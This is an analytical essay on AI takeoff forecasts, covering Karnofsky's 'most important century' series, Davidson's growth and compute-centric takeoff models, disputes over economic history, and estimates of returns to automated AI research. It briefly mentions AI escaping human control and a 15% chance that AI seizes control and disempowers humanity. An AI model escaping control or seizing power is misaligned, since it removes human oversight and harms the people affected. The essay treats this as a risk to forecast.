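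The closest match for Karnofsky's 67% is Davidson's 30%. Some of the remaining difference is reasonable, because PASTA should be easier to build than a replacement for every worker. Multiplying Karnofsky's 67% by Davidson's one third gives about a 22% chance of explosive growth. That figure still mixes the two definitions of AI, and Karnofsky's argument doesn't require 30% growth. An AI system that escaped human control without making anyone richer would satisfy the argument's second step.

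### The argument over economic history

Karnofsky used the long acceleration of economic growth to make the feedback loop believable and to weaken the presumption that growth will stay steady. How well the historical record supports either use is still disputed.

Roodman (2020), *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, which Open Philanthropy published in June 2020, provided the curve. Roodman used estimates of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. On suitably stretched axes, they fall close to a straight line, called a power law, which implies infinite output in 2047. He also describes a version with random shocks, so that an event like the Black Death can throw history off course. When he ran that model forward from 2019, the median year for infinite output was again 2047. His 95% range of 16 years either side describes the uncertainty about that median, whereas Davidson's range for explosive growth describes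 the spread of possible dates for the event itself.

Roodman acknowledged limits to his model. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was larger than in about 95% of the simulated histories. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also unexpectedly high, and output since 1990 was low, so the model did not fit the industrial revolution or recent growth very well. He took its prediction of infinite output as a sign that the human economy is unstable. When he added natural resources that growth could use up, output shot upward and then collapsed. He also recalled a 1960 paper by the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues that extended a similar curve for population and reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. But world population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and then fell by half.

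The oldest figures are extremely rough. Roodman's estimate for 10,000 BCE is $1.6 billion, which is four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020), who later reviewed a draft of Davidson's report, examined the data behind such curves. He found very little support for the claim that growth rates had risen in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. As far as he could tell, Kremer's influential population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all came from one speculative paragraph in an earlier book. The best-grounded datasets were, if anything, slightly at odds with the claim. He agreed that growth had sped up around the industrial revolution, but thought a single transition explained this at least as well as a long acceleration. He also suspected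 that Kremer's model gave innovation too much credit for early growth.

In the comments, a reviewer of Garfinkel's draft accepted that the population figures for 1 to 1500 CE were too noisy to use, since a 50% error in the estimate for year 1 could reverse the comparison with earlier growth. But he pointed out that discarding them also removes one of the main pieces of evidence against continuous acceleration. The rival account of three separate eras has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better, but it fits the period since 1500 poorly, even though the data are best there.

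In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko later used data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that population first grew exponentially, at about 0.03% a year. The growth rate then gradually rose, and population followed von Foerster's kind of curve only from around 1700. This suggests that Garfinkel is right about most of the past 12,000 years and his critic is right about the last three centuries, but the evidence covers population and doesn't settle what happened to output.

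In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky argued that even if Garfinkel was right and history was a series of distinct eras, a reasonable projection could still show explosive growth this century. Karnofsky's own best guess was that the data fit accelerating growth fairly well, but he was far from confident.

For this he relied on the economist Robin Hanson. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) investigated whether very long-run data could justify the high stock prices of the time. He modeled history as a series of "growth modes", each with a steady growth rate much higher than the one before. He calculated that if the next change resembled the earlier ones, the world economy could start doubling every two weeks or faster within a century. Even a "slow" new mode with a two-year doubling time would mean growth of about 41% a year. Twenty such doublings,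 more than in any earlier mode, would take 40 years and make the economy about a million times larger.

Karnofsky's reply is a sound answer to people who dismiss his claim out of hand. Under either account of history, growth has already risen far above its previous range, so anyone certain that it can't happen again needs a reason. Karnofsky conceded that his case would be a bit weaker if it had to rely on growth modes.

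The view that growth came in separate modes is less convincing as support for a change in this particular century. If growth has accelerated continuously, the trend points to the near future. With separate modes, the estimate depends on the method. Two great transitions, to farming and to industry, in about 10,000 years suggest a chance of about 2% per century. Hanson instead measured the length of each mode by how many times the economy doubled. Because a fast-growing economy doubles quickly, his method suggests that the next transition is close. Two past transitions are too few to show which method is better, and Karnofsky saw no very strong reason to expect the modes to follow a pattern.

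Karnofsky also argued that the theoretical case would be unaffected. Logically he was right, because AI workers could cause growth to accelerate even if a growing human population never had. But the distant past is the only period in which the whole loop may have operated on the world economy. Without evidence from that period, the theory depends mainly on estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find, and those vary enormously. Karnofsky said that the arguments would be "some amount weaker", which seems too mild.

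### Two criticisms of the series

Karnofsky's readers included many effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Some of the sharpest criticism came from that movement.

One complaint was that the central claim is too vague to test, because Karnofsky gave no way to measure a century's importance and compare it with others. On this view, much of the series makes the present feel extraordinary without giving more reason to expect advanced AI. Rapid growth is unusual, but that is no reason to expect PASTA by 2100 rather than 2300. Great uncertainty about the date is a reason to consider late arrivals as well as early ones.

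The complaint about vagueness is only partly fair, because the burden-of-proof post gives a chain of probabilities for events that could fail to happen, and readers can dispute any step. On the second point, Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, whether he was arguing that AI would come because the times were strange. Karnofsky said no. His central claim was that transformative AI could arrive this century, and he had included the material about strange times to answer people, including his earlier self, who found that idea too suspicious to consider. He also said that he didn't expect the old curve toward infinite growth to continue by default, because more resources no longer led to more people. These are good answers, but they mean that the positive case depends entirely on the AI forecasts.

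Another group of outside readers therefore checked the forecasts. They compared Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* post with the reports it drew on, found that he had represented them accurately, and judged his own probabilities reasonable. But they asked how he had weighed the sources against one another, and noted that six of the nine pieces in his summary came from Open Philanthropy, where he was co-chief executive.

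Karnofsky had already disclosed that connection, and after seeing an earlier version of the criticism he added a footnote explaining why one of the reports had received no outside review. The question about weights matters more. The survey, the biological anchors and the semi-informative priors gave probabilities of 70%, 80% and 20% by 2100, which average 57%. To reach 67%, the priors would have to count for only about 15% of the total. That weighting is defensible if one thinks, as Karnofsky did, that the biological anchors were the most informative of the three. But it makes his two-thirds estimate depend heavily on Cotra's model, and Davidson's report can't support that reliance.

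### Where Karnofsky stands now

By 2025 Karnofsky had left Open Philanthropy and was working at the AI company Anthropic. On August 28, 2025, the podcast Clearer Thinking released an interview with him, *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*. According to the episode notes, his job was to help design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, and to prepare for highly advanced AI. The notes still direct listeners to the 2021 series, and the interview returned to several of its questions, including whether economic growth can last and whether large numbers of AI systems could speed up research.

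Karnofsky has since talked more about what to do. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argued that AI safety had changed from a mostly theoretical subject into one with plenty of well-defined projects, and he listed 39 of them. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, wrote that Karnofsky said people with almost any skill could now help with "maybe humanity's most important event ever".

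## How the 2023 compute-centric framework rebuilt the feedback

In 2021 neither Davidson nor Karnofsky had worked out how long AI would take to go from doing a small part of people's work to doing all of it. The question became more pressing in 2022, when Cotra concluded that AI would probably speed up AI research before it transformed the rest of the economy. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson tried to answer it with a computer simulation called the Full Takeoff Model.

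Cotra assumed that chips and algorithms would keep improving at steady rates until somebody could afford to train a sufficiently capable system. In Davidson's model, those rates depend on how much research people pay for and how much of it AI can do. This is the same ideas feedback loop within one industry, where better AI does more of the research, which leads to better AI. A reviewer described the model as a "macroeconomics-style computational model" in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*.

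A fast takeoff would leave people little time to notice that AI had become dangerous and respond. In the full version of his analysis, the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson added that fewer companies and countries would be able to keep up with the leader.

### Counting tasks

Davidson's full report measures AI progress by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could do. A cognitive task is any part of a job that somebody could do remotely or that the worker's brain does. A plumber's job is partly physical, but looking at a leak and deciding how to fix it is a cognitive task. Davidson weighted each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. If people earned 2% of the world's pay for writing code, automating all coding would count as 2%.

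In the framework, AI can "readily" automate a task if replacing the people who do it would be profitable and firms could make the necessary changes within a year of making automation a priority. There must also be enough chips for AI to replace all those people. If people write a billion emails a day, for example, AI must be able to write more than a billion.

Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%, which he called artificial general intelligence (AGI). He admitted that the 20% starting point was fairly arbitrary. At 5%, a single success such as self-driving cars might account for most of the total, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the world. Workers receive about half of the world's annual output of $100 trillion, so 20% of their tasks is worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

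### One turn of the loop

Training an AI model takes a huge number of arithmetic operations, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). A better algorithm gets the same result with fewer operations. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If the algorithms of 2025 are ten times as efficient as those of 2020, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten FLOP in 2020.

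For each short period of simulated time, the model goes through five steps. The equations here leave out some details, such as the delay between designing a better chip and making it.

1. Calculate the effective compute of the largest training run, E = S × H × D. S is the efficiency of the software, H is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, and D is the number of dollars spent on the run.
2. Find x, the share of tasks that AI can do at that level of E. In Davidson's best-guess settings, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP and 100% at 10^36, counting in FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The model fills in the shares between and below those points.
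3. Calculate how much work people and AI do together, Y = [x·a^ρ + (1 − x)·h^ρ]^(1/ρ). Here a is AI's output on each task it has taken over, and h is people's output on each remaining task. The model uses a formula of this kind for the world's output and again for research on software and on chips.
4. Add the new research to the running totals, C_S for software and C_H for hardware, and improve both technologies. S grows in proportion to C_S^1.25 and H in proportion to C_H^5.
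5. Raise D, because a larger economy can spend more on chips and because people devote a growing share of it to AI. Then return to step 1.

Growth rates add when quantities multiply, so if software, chips and spending grow at 30%, 25% and 20% a year (compounding continuously), effective compute grows at 75% a year.

Step 4 is the semi-endogenous research equation in a form that adds up past research, with the returns to research, r, as its exponents. Each doubling of cumulative research produces about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, which matches Jones's estimate for chips, but only 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Davidson called the evidence on software shaky. Most measurements in particular fields showed algorithmic efficiency doubling every one to two years, but he followed Cotra in assuming a slower doubling time of 2.5 years for AGI.

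The model also includes a "parallelization penalty", which corresponds to Jones's λ. It raises each year's research to a power, 0.7 in the best-guess settings, before adding it to the total, so doubling a year's research increases its contribution by only about 62%.

The parameter ρ in step 3 has the same role as in the laundry example, with tasks in place of machines and workers. Davidson's best guess of −0.5 gives an elasticity of substitution of two thirds, so the tasks AI can't do limit how much the others can raise output. Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks. People move to the other half and produce twice as much of each, and AI at least matches them on its own tasks, so output at least doubles. More AI raises output further, but even unlimited AI can't raise it more than eightfold. In general, automating a fraction x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^3,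 which is between 1.25 and 2 for 20% of tasks and between 4 and 64 for 75%.

In the full model, some tasks also require machinery, which neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no new machinery would raise output only about sixfold, and the full report's figure is about fourfold. The same AGI would speed up chip research about a hundredfold. In software research, the scarce equipment is the computers that researchers use for experiments.

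Finally, the world in the model "wakes up" to AI when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. Growth in research input for chips then rises from about 4% to 17% a year, and growth in labor for software research rises from about 20% to 25%. Global spending on AI chips doubles about every three years, and the share of those chips used in the largest training run rises steeply until it reaches a cap. Davidson chose these figures after looking at the growth of the semiconductor industry, wartime munitions production, and American defense and space research after the Second World War.

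Higher research spending improves chips gradually, because chip quality depends on cumulative spending. When growth in annual spending rises from 5% to 17%, growth in the cumulative total takes about eight years to reach even 10%.

### The effective FLOP gap

The effective FLOP gap is the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AGI and the amount needed to train AI that can readily do 20% of tasks. Davidson's best guess was 10,000, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million was plausible. Neither kind of AI existed in 2023, so he estimated the gap from indirect evidence.

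| Evidence | Davidson's reasoning | Gap, in factors of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of existing AI | AGI needs 10^36 FLOP, and AI trained with 10^27 still couldn't do 20% of tasks | Less than 9 |
| Language models | GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and two more jumps of that size might cross the gap | About 5 |
| Brain size | A brain ten times as large might add 120 IQ points, enough to cross the gap, and an AI model ten times as large might need 100 times the training | About 2 |
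| Partial automation | Reorganizing a job so that AI does a fifth of it is hard, so AI that manages it may be nearly capable of the whole job | Smaller |
| Long tasks | Training on tasks that take a month could need over 100,000 times as much compute as training on tasks that take ten seconds | More than 5 |

The brain-size estimate is the weakest. It starts from data suggesting that a 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points, and Davidson described his extrapolation to a tenfold difference as heroic. The estimate also treats intelligence as a single scale, but AI is much better than people at some things and much worse at others, so it could take over many easy tasks long before it could do the hard ones.

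Davidson developed this point in a shorter post on the forum LessWrong, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He suggested that simple methods may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, without coming close to automating the rest. If AI took over 20% of today's tasks in a similarly piecemeal way over several decades, people might see it as ordinary progress. This historical comparison seems a better guide to the economy than a comparison of skulls, and it favors a wide gap.

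### Crossing the gap with and without AI's help

As a simplified example of what the feedback does, suppose the gap is four factors of ten and human effort alone raises effective compute by half a factor of ten each year, or about threefold, so that crossing the gap takes eight years. Davidson also got eight years in a rough calculation, although his annual rate started at 0.7 factors of ten and fell to 0.4 once the largest run could no longer take a bigger share of the world's chips.

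The table assumes that AI contributes to progress. Each tenfold increase in effective compute lets AI do another 20% of tasks, and progress speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − x), where x is the share of tasks AI can do. This is the smallest speedup the formula allows.

| Increase in effective compute | Share of tasks AI can do | Years without AI's help | Average speedup | Years with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
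| First tenfold | 20% to 40% | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Second tenfold | 40% to 60% | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Third tenfold | 60% to 80% | 2 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| Fourth tenfold | 80% to 100% | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Whole gap | 20% to 100% | 8 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

AI's help cuts the crossing time from 8 years to 3.2, and the last step takes about ten weeks. If unlimited AI workers did the automated tasks, the speedup would be 1/(1 − x)^3 and the whole crossing would take about one year. Applying the parallelization penalty of 0.7 to the first, smaller speedup gives about four years. The example is generous in letting AI speed up the growth of spending as much as it speeds up research. It also ignores that ideas get harder to find as research accumulates.

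The full model, which treats human investment more carefully and includes some additional bottlenecks, gives a similar result. Crossing the gap takes about 12 years without AI's help and about five with it.

### Results

Those five years come from a single run with the best guess for every parameter. Davidson's collaborators at Epoch, who wrote the code, also ran the model 10,000 times, drawing parameters at random from ranges he had chosen (a Monte Carlo simulation). They posted the results on a website with a "playground" where visitors can change the assumptions, as described in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

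The median takeoff lasted about three years. This was shorter than in the best-guess run, partly because many random draws implied that AI in 2023 could automate more of the economy than it actually could. The program redrew those values, which lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 factors of ten. The simulations also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work, so that AI might be doing 40% of it by the time it could do 20% of tasks in the wider economy.

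The table gives takeoff times in years, assuming full automation arrives by 2100. One simulation in ten was faster than the 10th-percentile time.

| Percentile | All cognitive tasks | AI research tasks only | All tasks, if AGI is easier to train | Davidson's own estimate, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 3 |
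| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 6.1 | 20 |
| 99% | 28 | 30.7 | 20 | |

Takeoff for AI research takes longer because it is measured from an earlier point, when AI can do 20% of research tasks. The column for easier AGI uses a median training requirement of about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36.

Davidson adjusted the results by eye to get his own estimate. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff of under a year, mostly because a discovery might suddenly make AI much better, and he made takeoff about 30% longer overall to allow for practical delays. In the LessWrong post he called his probabilities "still very much in flux".

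Davidson also varied one parameter at a time between its conservative and aggressive values. These seven affected takeoff speed most, in this order.

| Rank | Parameter | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Effective compute needed to train AGI | 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms |
| 2 | Effective FLOP gap | 10,000 |
| 3 | Parallelization penalty | 0.7 |
| 4 | Returns to software research | 1.25 |
| 5 | How much easier AI research is to automate than other work | Somewhat easier |
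| 6 | How far the remaining human tasks hold back research (ρ) | −0.5 |
| 7 | How far longer thinking can make up for a smaller training run | A training run 10 to 1,000 times smaller |

The amount of compute needed to train AGI matters so much because it limits the size of the gap. If AGI needs only a thousand times more effective compute than the largest run so far, the gap can't be larger than a thousand. Developers could then cross most of a small gap within a year or two, just by devoting more of the world's chips to one training run.

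The last parameter comes from experiments in which AI did better when it ran for longer on each problem. OpenAI found that generating 100 answers to a math problem and choosing the best improved results as much as using a model 30 times the size. Davidson estimated that by the time somebody could train AGI, there would be enough chips to run about 10 trillion copies of it. Developers could use those chips to run a weaker model for longer and get the same output. Including this possibility brought full automation forward by about five years in the best-guess run.

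The median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's original model with the same training requirements. Davidson also thought AI would probably go from AGI to far beyond human ability within a year, largely because so many copies of it could work on software.

### What came from 2021 and what changed

Most of the model's economics had appeared in the 2021 report, but Davidson used it to answer a narrower question.

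| Part of the argument | 2021 report | 2023 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Semi-endogenous equation for the whole economy's technology | The same kind of equation, fitted separately to AI software and chips |
| What output pays for | More AI workers | More chips, which allow more AI workers and larger training runs |
| Hard-to-replace work | Imperfect substitution can hold back growth | Imperfect substitution between tasks holds back output and AI research |
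| When capable AI arrives | Other people's forecasts | A result of the model, given the training requirements |
| Main outcome | GWP growth above 30% a year | The share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate |
| Timescale | This century | The years between 20% and 100% |
| Scarce input | Human labor | Compute |

Davidson dropped part of the 2021 loop by letting technology in the wider economy improve at a fixed rate, so AI in the 2023 model doesn't speed up research in fields such as medicine or farming. AI still raises output by doing more of the work, and the extra output pays for more chips, but new ideas now add to the feedback only in software and hardware. That makes acceleration easier to produce, because the model's returns to research on software and chips are far higher than Jones's figure for the American economy as a whole.

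The change in outcome answers much of Korinek's objection that an AI boom might barely show up in GWP. In the full report, Davidson wrote that scarce machinery could hold output down even if AI systems did an enormous amount of cognitive work, and that economic signs might appear only long after AI had become dangerous. He cited a similar argument by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

GWP remained a secondary result. Two years before full automation, the median doubling time of the world economy was 2.4 years, or growth of about 33% a year. On these figures, the economy passes the 2021 report's threshold for explosive growth shortly before AI can do every cognitive task. Davidson warned that this was almost certainly too fast, because the model assumes that AI is put to work as soon as it is capable.

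Davidson also compared his expectations with Roodman's history of GWP, using a test proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that divides the time the economy takes to double by the time it takes to double again. If a doubling takes 24 years and the next takes eight, the ratio is three. From 1100 to 1913, four successive ratios were between two and three, and every ratio since then has been below two. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of three or four during the arrival of advanced AI, followed by ratios slightly below two. He thought there was more than a 20% chance of a ratio above eight.

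### The tasks between the two estimates

Davidson estimated the compute needed to automate 20% and 100% of tasks, and the model's code uses a fixed rule to fill in the figures for every other share. A critic who read the code found that, oddly, widening the gap between the two estimates also spreads out the compute requirements for the first 20% of tasks.

Suppose somebody raises the requirement for the hardest tasks from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP but, having learned nothing new about easier tasks, leaves the requirement for 20% of tasks at 10^32. Under the rule, the requirement for 5% of tasks still falls by more than a factor of ten, from about 4×10^30 to 3×10^29. AI becomes useful sooner, and the world wakes up to it about two and a half years earlier. When the critic rewrote the code so that the requirements for easier tasks didn't change, takeoff in this scenario lasted 11 years instead of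 about 8.6.

Davidson replied that if tasks lie close together above 20%, they probably lie closer together below it too. That supports some link between the two ranges, but not this particular rule. The rule also fits poorly with his own report, in which he expected the distance from 1% to 20% to be at least roughly as large as the distance from 20% to 100%. The best-guess settings make it about half as large, counted in factors of ten.

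The critic also disputed Davidson's argument in the LessWrong post that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means earlier AGI, because AI that can help with research arrives sooner. In the model, making takeoff two years shorter delayed full automation by about three years. But whatever slows takeoff may also weaken the feedback. If firms find it hard to fit AI into their work, for example, the gap may be wider and human tasks may hold back research more. When the critic widened the gap to 10^7, lowered ρ to −1.25 and removed the option of longer thinking, takeoff became slower and AGI arrived later. Davidson's lesson therefore holds when only the gap changes, which is a narrower claim than he made.

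Another difficulty is that the model counts only tasks that existed in 2020, while automation may create jobs that AI can't do. Davidson suggested allowing for this by lowering ρ and including the new tasks in the requirement for AGI. The critic objected that forecasters would then need to know how the economy had changed before they could use a model designed to predict the change. This objection is strong if takeoff lasts decades, but weaker if it lasts three years.

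### The anchor at 10^36 FLOP

The most important parameter, the compute needed to train AGI, has very little direct evidence behind it. The estimate of 10^36 FLOP comes from the biological anchors approach, and as of 2023 nobody had trained a system with even a billionth of that amount. The largest run Davidson considered used 3×10^24 FLOP.

Critics disagreed about whether the figure was too high or too low. Some forecasters preferred much lower requirements, around 3×10^29. Davidson reran the simulations with a median of 10^31, which brought the median date of full automation forward to 2033 and shortened takeoff to 1.7 years. Publishing that run was a useful reply because it showed readers how much the results depended on the assumed requirement.

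A reviewer who argued for later dates questioned whether any amount of compute would be enough for 2020-style models, which he thought lacked reliable abstract reasoning. He also worried that good training data would run short, or get worse as AI-written text filled the internet. Davidson's compute requirement allows for more than the first objection suggests, because it gives experts two to five years to experiment with the additional compute before they design the final training run. But Davidson agreed that leaving out data was a limitation, since shortages would slow takeoff and a rapid increase in supply would speed it up.

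The same reviewer argued for a much harsher parallelization penalty. Changing the parameter from 0.7 to 0.1 delayed full automation from 2040 to 2045 in the best-guess run. But at 0.1, doubling the research done in a year adds only 7% to progress, which seems extreme. Other readers replied that AI may make each researcher faster instead of adding researchers who duplicate one another's work, and that a penalty for duplication shouldn't apply to such speedups.

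### Delays and the moment of waking up

In Davidson's model, there is no lag between developing AI and using it, and people whose jobs AI takes over move to other tasks at once. In reality, new technologies typically take decades to noticeably affect economic growth. Unions and companies that stand to lose would resist, and governments would hesitate to let AI make important decisions.

Davidson replied that takeoff, as he defined it, concerns what AI could do, so slow adoption in hospitals or law firms doesn't lengthen it directly. Delays matter if they slow AI research or chip-making, and he expected them to be shorter there because those industries are less regulated and don't have to win the public's trust. In the LessWrong post he guessed that AI would go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them in about three years, but that its use would take about ten years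 to grow from 20% of tasks to more than 95%. This assumed that AI did what people wanted. If AI systems had goals of their own and seized control, their impact could be very sudden. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before it added $3 trillion a year to the economy outside AI research.

The reply is reasonable, but it makes the forecast harder to check, because it might be difficult to tell whether AI could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work within a year if firms made it a priority.

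Davidson called his model's treatment of investment "hacky". Spending speeds up when AI reaches 6% of tasks, regardless of whether investors expect a profit. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed a later model called GATE, thought it better represented how AI earns money and how people invest that money in new chip factories.

### Inputs that later evidence has overtaken

The 2023 figures for growth in effective compute quickly became outdated. In the original interactive model, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year before the wake-up. By early 2025, Epoch's newer measurements put the actual rate at about twelvefold, with the compute in the largest runs growing four to five times a year and algorithms becoming about three times as efficient. At that rate, software efficiency doubles in under eight months, whereas Davidson had assumed 2.5 years. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes about ten years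 at 2.5-fold a year, but less than four at twelvefold, even if AI contributes nothing to the research. Growth this fast can't last indefinitely, because much of it comes from increased spending. If it continued until about 2030, the next generation of training runs and the data centers to serve customers could cost close to $1 trillion.

The wake-up also came earlier than in the best-guess run, which put it around 2034. When Davidson wrote, the world spent about $20 billion a year on AI software research and about $100 billion on chip research. By 2025, annual investment in AI had reached hundreds of billions of dollars.

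Davidson's estimate that AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks is also out of date. One update of the model used a central guess that the best systems of late 2024 could do 2.5% of AI research tasks, with a range of 1% to 10%. The guess drew on tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which those systems matched researchers who had about four hours but did much worse than people given more time. The same update estimated that those systems had used about 10^27 effective FLOP. Davidson had predicted that AI at that level still wouldn't manage 20% of tasks, and he seems to have been right.

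With Epoch's faster growth rates, the updated model moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the requirement for AGI to about 2×10^32 FLOP, to fit the new guess about AI research, moved it to late 2028. The length of the transition changed much less, with the time from the wake-up to full automation falling from about four years to between two and three.

However, these revisions can't confirm how long takeoff will last. To estimate the requirement for AGI from "AI can do 2.5% of research tasks", the update used Davidson's assumption that AGI needs about a million times as much effective compute as AI that can do 1% of tasks. Progress since 2023 has shown that AI developers can increase effective compute much faster than he expected, but his estimate of how much they need still depends on guesses based on brains, benchmarks and the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

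## Whether automating AI research alone makes progress accelerate

The feedback loop in Davidson's 2021 report ran through the whole economy, and his 2023 framework still relied on rising spending and better chips. By 2025 he and several other researchers were studying a much smaller loop that could run inside one AI company. Better software lets the company run more AI researchers on the chips it already has, and those AI researchers write better software. If this loop keeps AI progress accelerating while the number of chips stays the same, it produces a software intelligence explosion.

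A loop confined to AI research avoids many of the delays in the economy-wide version, such as building factories, persuading hospitals to adopt AI and waiting for a larger economy to pay for more computers. Something like it already happens on a small scale. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms and found changes that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%.

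The drawback is that acceleration then depends on one technology, software. In the economy-wide loop, more output also buys more machines, which helps make up for ideas getting harder to find. With chips fixed, software improvements alone have to make up for this.

### The threshold

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that the explosion might not happen, because improvements may become too hard to find or some other input may run short.

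Jones's semi-endogenous equation shows where the dividing line is. Let S be the efficiency of AI software and R the number of researchers working on it:

growth rate of S = δ·R^λ / S^β

Once AI does all the research and the chips are fixed, R is proportional to S, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher. Replacing R with S gives:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ−β)

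Growth speeds up as software improves if r, the ratio λ/β, is larger than 1. The growth rate stays constant if r is exactly 1 and falls if r is below 1.

If r is 0.8, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of about 2.4 for each doubling of software efficiency. The number of AI researchers only doubles over the same period, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 19% longer than the last. If r is 1.5, cumulative research only has to grow by a factor of about 1.6, so each doubling takes about 21% less time than the last.

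The table shows how many months each doubling takes, assuming the first takes six months and researchers don't duplicate one another's work (λ = 1).

| Doubling of software efficiency | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 7.1 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 3rd | 8.5 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| 4th | 10.1 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 5th | 12.0 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| 10th | 28.5 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Total for ten doublings | 148 | 60 | 26 |

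Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. With r at 1.5, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within 29 months, so it must stop applying before then. With r at 0.8, software still becomes 1,000 times as efficient, but this takes more than 12 years. Whatever the value of r, automating research could also cause a large one-time jump in speed at the start if companies could run many more AI researchers than they have employees.

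Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects that duplicated work also affects the speed. Duplication doesn't move the threshold, because r already includes λ, but it makes progress speed up less above the threshold and slow down less below it. The default settings of *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, imply a λ of 0.4. With that λ and r still at 1.5, each doubling takes only 9% less time than the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes 68 months instead of 29. Two people can therefore agree that r is above 1 and still disagree about whether governments would have about two years to react or almost six.

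### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed a fully automated loop, so researchers estimate r from past data. Epoch AI describes the usual method, which compares how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. If software efficiency triples each year while research effort doubles, efficiency doubles about 1.6 times for each doubling of research effort, so r is about 1.6. This calculation is exact only when software efficiency grows at a steady rate.

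In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for five kinds of software. For each kind except chess, the table gives a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value, according to their statistical model.

| Type of software | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Chess (the program Stockfish) | 0.83 |
| Computer vision | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how little practice an AI needs to learn a task) | 0.5 to 3.7 |
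| SAT solvers (programs that look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions) | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (finding the best use of limited resources) | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Only the range for SAT solvers is entirely above 1. Chess has the best data, and its estimate is below 1. Erdil and colleagues called the evidence that research effort drove progress weak even for chess, because they couldn't correct for the effect of progress on effort. For example, a program that is improving quickly may attract more developers. They also found that dividing the two growth rates overestimated the returns for chess, probably by a lot.

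Modelers have often reduced these results to one number. *GATE* takes returns of about 1.25 from them, the figure Davidson used for software in 2023. Daniel Eth and Davidson reached a similar view in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report for the research organization Forethought. They compared progress in several areas of software with the growth in research needed to sustain it, and concluded that software was probably improving faster. If so, r is above 1, and fully automating AI research would make progress accelerate.

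Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, were more cautious. They put the chance of sustained acceleration at about 50% for the software loop, 65% for the loop through better chip technology and 80% for the loop through making more chips. They called the work a rough research note.

More recent data on language models don't settle whether progress would accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. They assumed that research inputs also triple, because research staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. This gives an r of exactly 1, but other estimates of algorithmic progress that they list would give very different values. The last column of the table keeps their assumption that research inputs triple.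 Pretraining is the stage at which a language model learns from a huge body of text.

| What the estimate covers | Improvement per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

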